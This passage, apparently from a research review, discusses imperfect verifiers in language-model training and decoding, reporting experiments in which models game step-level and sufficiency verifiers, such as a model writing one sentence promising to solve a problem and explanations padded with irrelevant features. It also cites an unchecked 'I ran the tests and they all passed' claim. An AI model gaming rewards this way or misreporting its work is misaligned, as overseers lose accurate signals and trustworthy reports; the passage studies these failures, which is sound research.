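*SyRuP* (2026) uses token-level guidance to make a model follow its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer provides. It scores likely tokens using a learned reward and a measure of how much the instructions change each token's probability. An instruction to answer in French affects the first token, but it may take a sentence or two before it is clear whether a reply breaks an instruction not to give legal advice.

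Waiting for more text before scoring does not help catch some dishonest claims. "I ran the tests and they all passed" is a complete claim after one sentence. A scorer can check it only with a record of what the model did, because the reply alone does not show whether the claim is true.

The math benchmarks ProcessBench and Hard2Verify mark where a solution goes wrong. The alignment experiments described earlier compare whole replies or their beginnings and do not mark the sentence where a reply becomes harmful or misleading, so they can show that one method's replies are better on average, but not which design would have caught a particular harm first.

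One kind of honesty, whether an explanation gives the real reasons for a decision, can be measured exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a model explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program's rules use ten features of a request, with 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features determined each decision.

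The first test of imperfect verifiers used pairs of explanations. A verifier that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision favoured the worse explanation 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. Another checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It was wrong on 20.8% of pairs, because an explanation also passes if it adds irrelevant features of the request to the real reasons, which misleads the reader about what mattered.

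### Training against an imperfect verifier

A verifier's errors matter more when a model learns to exploit them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2024 AIME problems, using only a step-level verifier's score as the reward, and repeated the experiment with a second verifier.

With a small Skywork verifier, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem. Because the reward was the lowest step score, a solution with only one harmless step received a high reward.

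The experiment shows that the score can rise almost to its maximum without any useful improvement in the answers. Accuracy was close to zero from the start, so this is not a case of a capable model losing its ability.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork verifier had rewarded by rewording the trained model's solutions to the 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, then fell to 0.472 after rewording. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain does not necessarily reflect correct reasoning.

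Rewording ordinary solutions hardly affected the scores, so the sensitivity to style appeared only after training had exploited it. Larger changes exposed other weaknesses in 7-billion-parameter verifiers. When a solution contained a false assumption, the Qwen verifier's score fell by 0.78 on average, but the Skywork verifier's fell by only 0.15. When the question was missing, the Qwen verifier's score fell by only 0.07 and the Skywork verifier's by 0.20. A verifier can therefore give a high score to text that looks like sound reasoning even when it has no question to compare the text with.

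Arunkumar and colleagues scored every explanation with an exact checker, so they could track the explanations' true quality throughout training. The checker tests the reasons for a decision, not successive steps of reasoning. When they also used the exact score as the reward, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on rules it had not seen in training.

When the reward measured whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, the score on that measure reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. In one explanation from late in training, the model cited eight features when three had determined the decision. When the reward depended only on the right decision, nearly every explanation received full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

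Training with a language-model judge, which is also an imperfect verifier, left the model about as accurate as training with the exact reward. In ten further runs with other models and settings, training with the verifier that rewarded sufficient features always led to a lower exact score than training with the exact reward. The difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of those runs, but its size varied too much to predict.

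Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a developer cannot find a verifier's errors from its feedback alone. If the verifier accepts two answers and only one is correct, the training record would be the same whichever one was correct. They propose checking some accepted answers independently and using the results to correct the training.

### The same weaknesses at run time

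These experiments concern training, which can make a rare kind of text common. A decoder can only choose among texts that the frozen model already produces. An ordinary model almost never stops after announcing that it will solve a problem, so best-of-$N$ would rarely have such a reply among its candidates.

A search that compares individual steps is more likely to choose harmless steps that achieve little, because many solutions contain them. When Fadeeva and colleagues guided a search by correctness alone, it kept choosing such steps.

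Choosing among finished answers does not remove the problem either. If 5% of a model's explanations cite every feature of the request, a set of 32 samples has an 81% chance of containing at least one such explanation. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient gives it the same full score as an explanation that cites only the real reasons.
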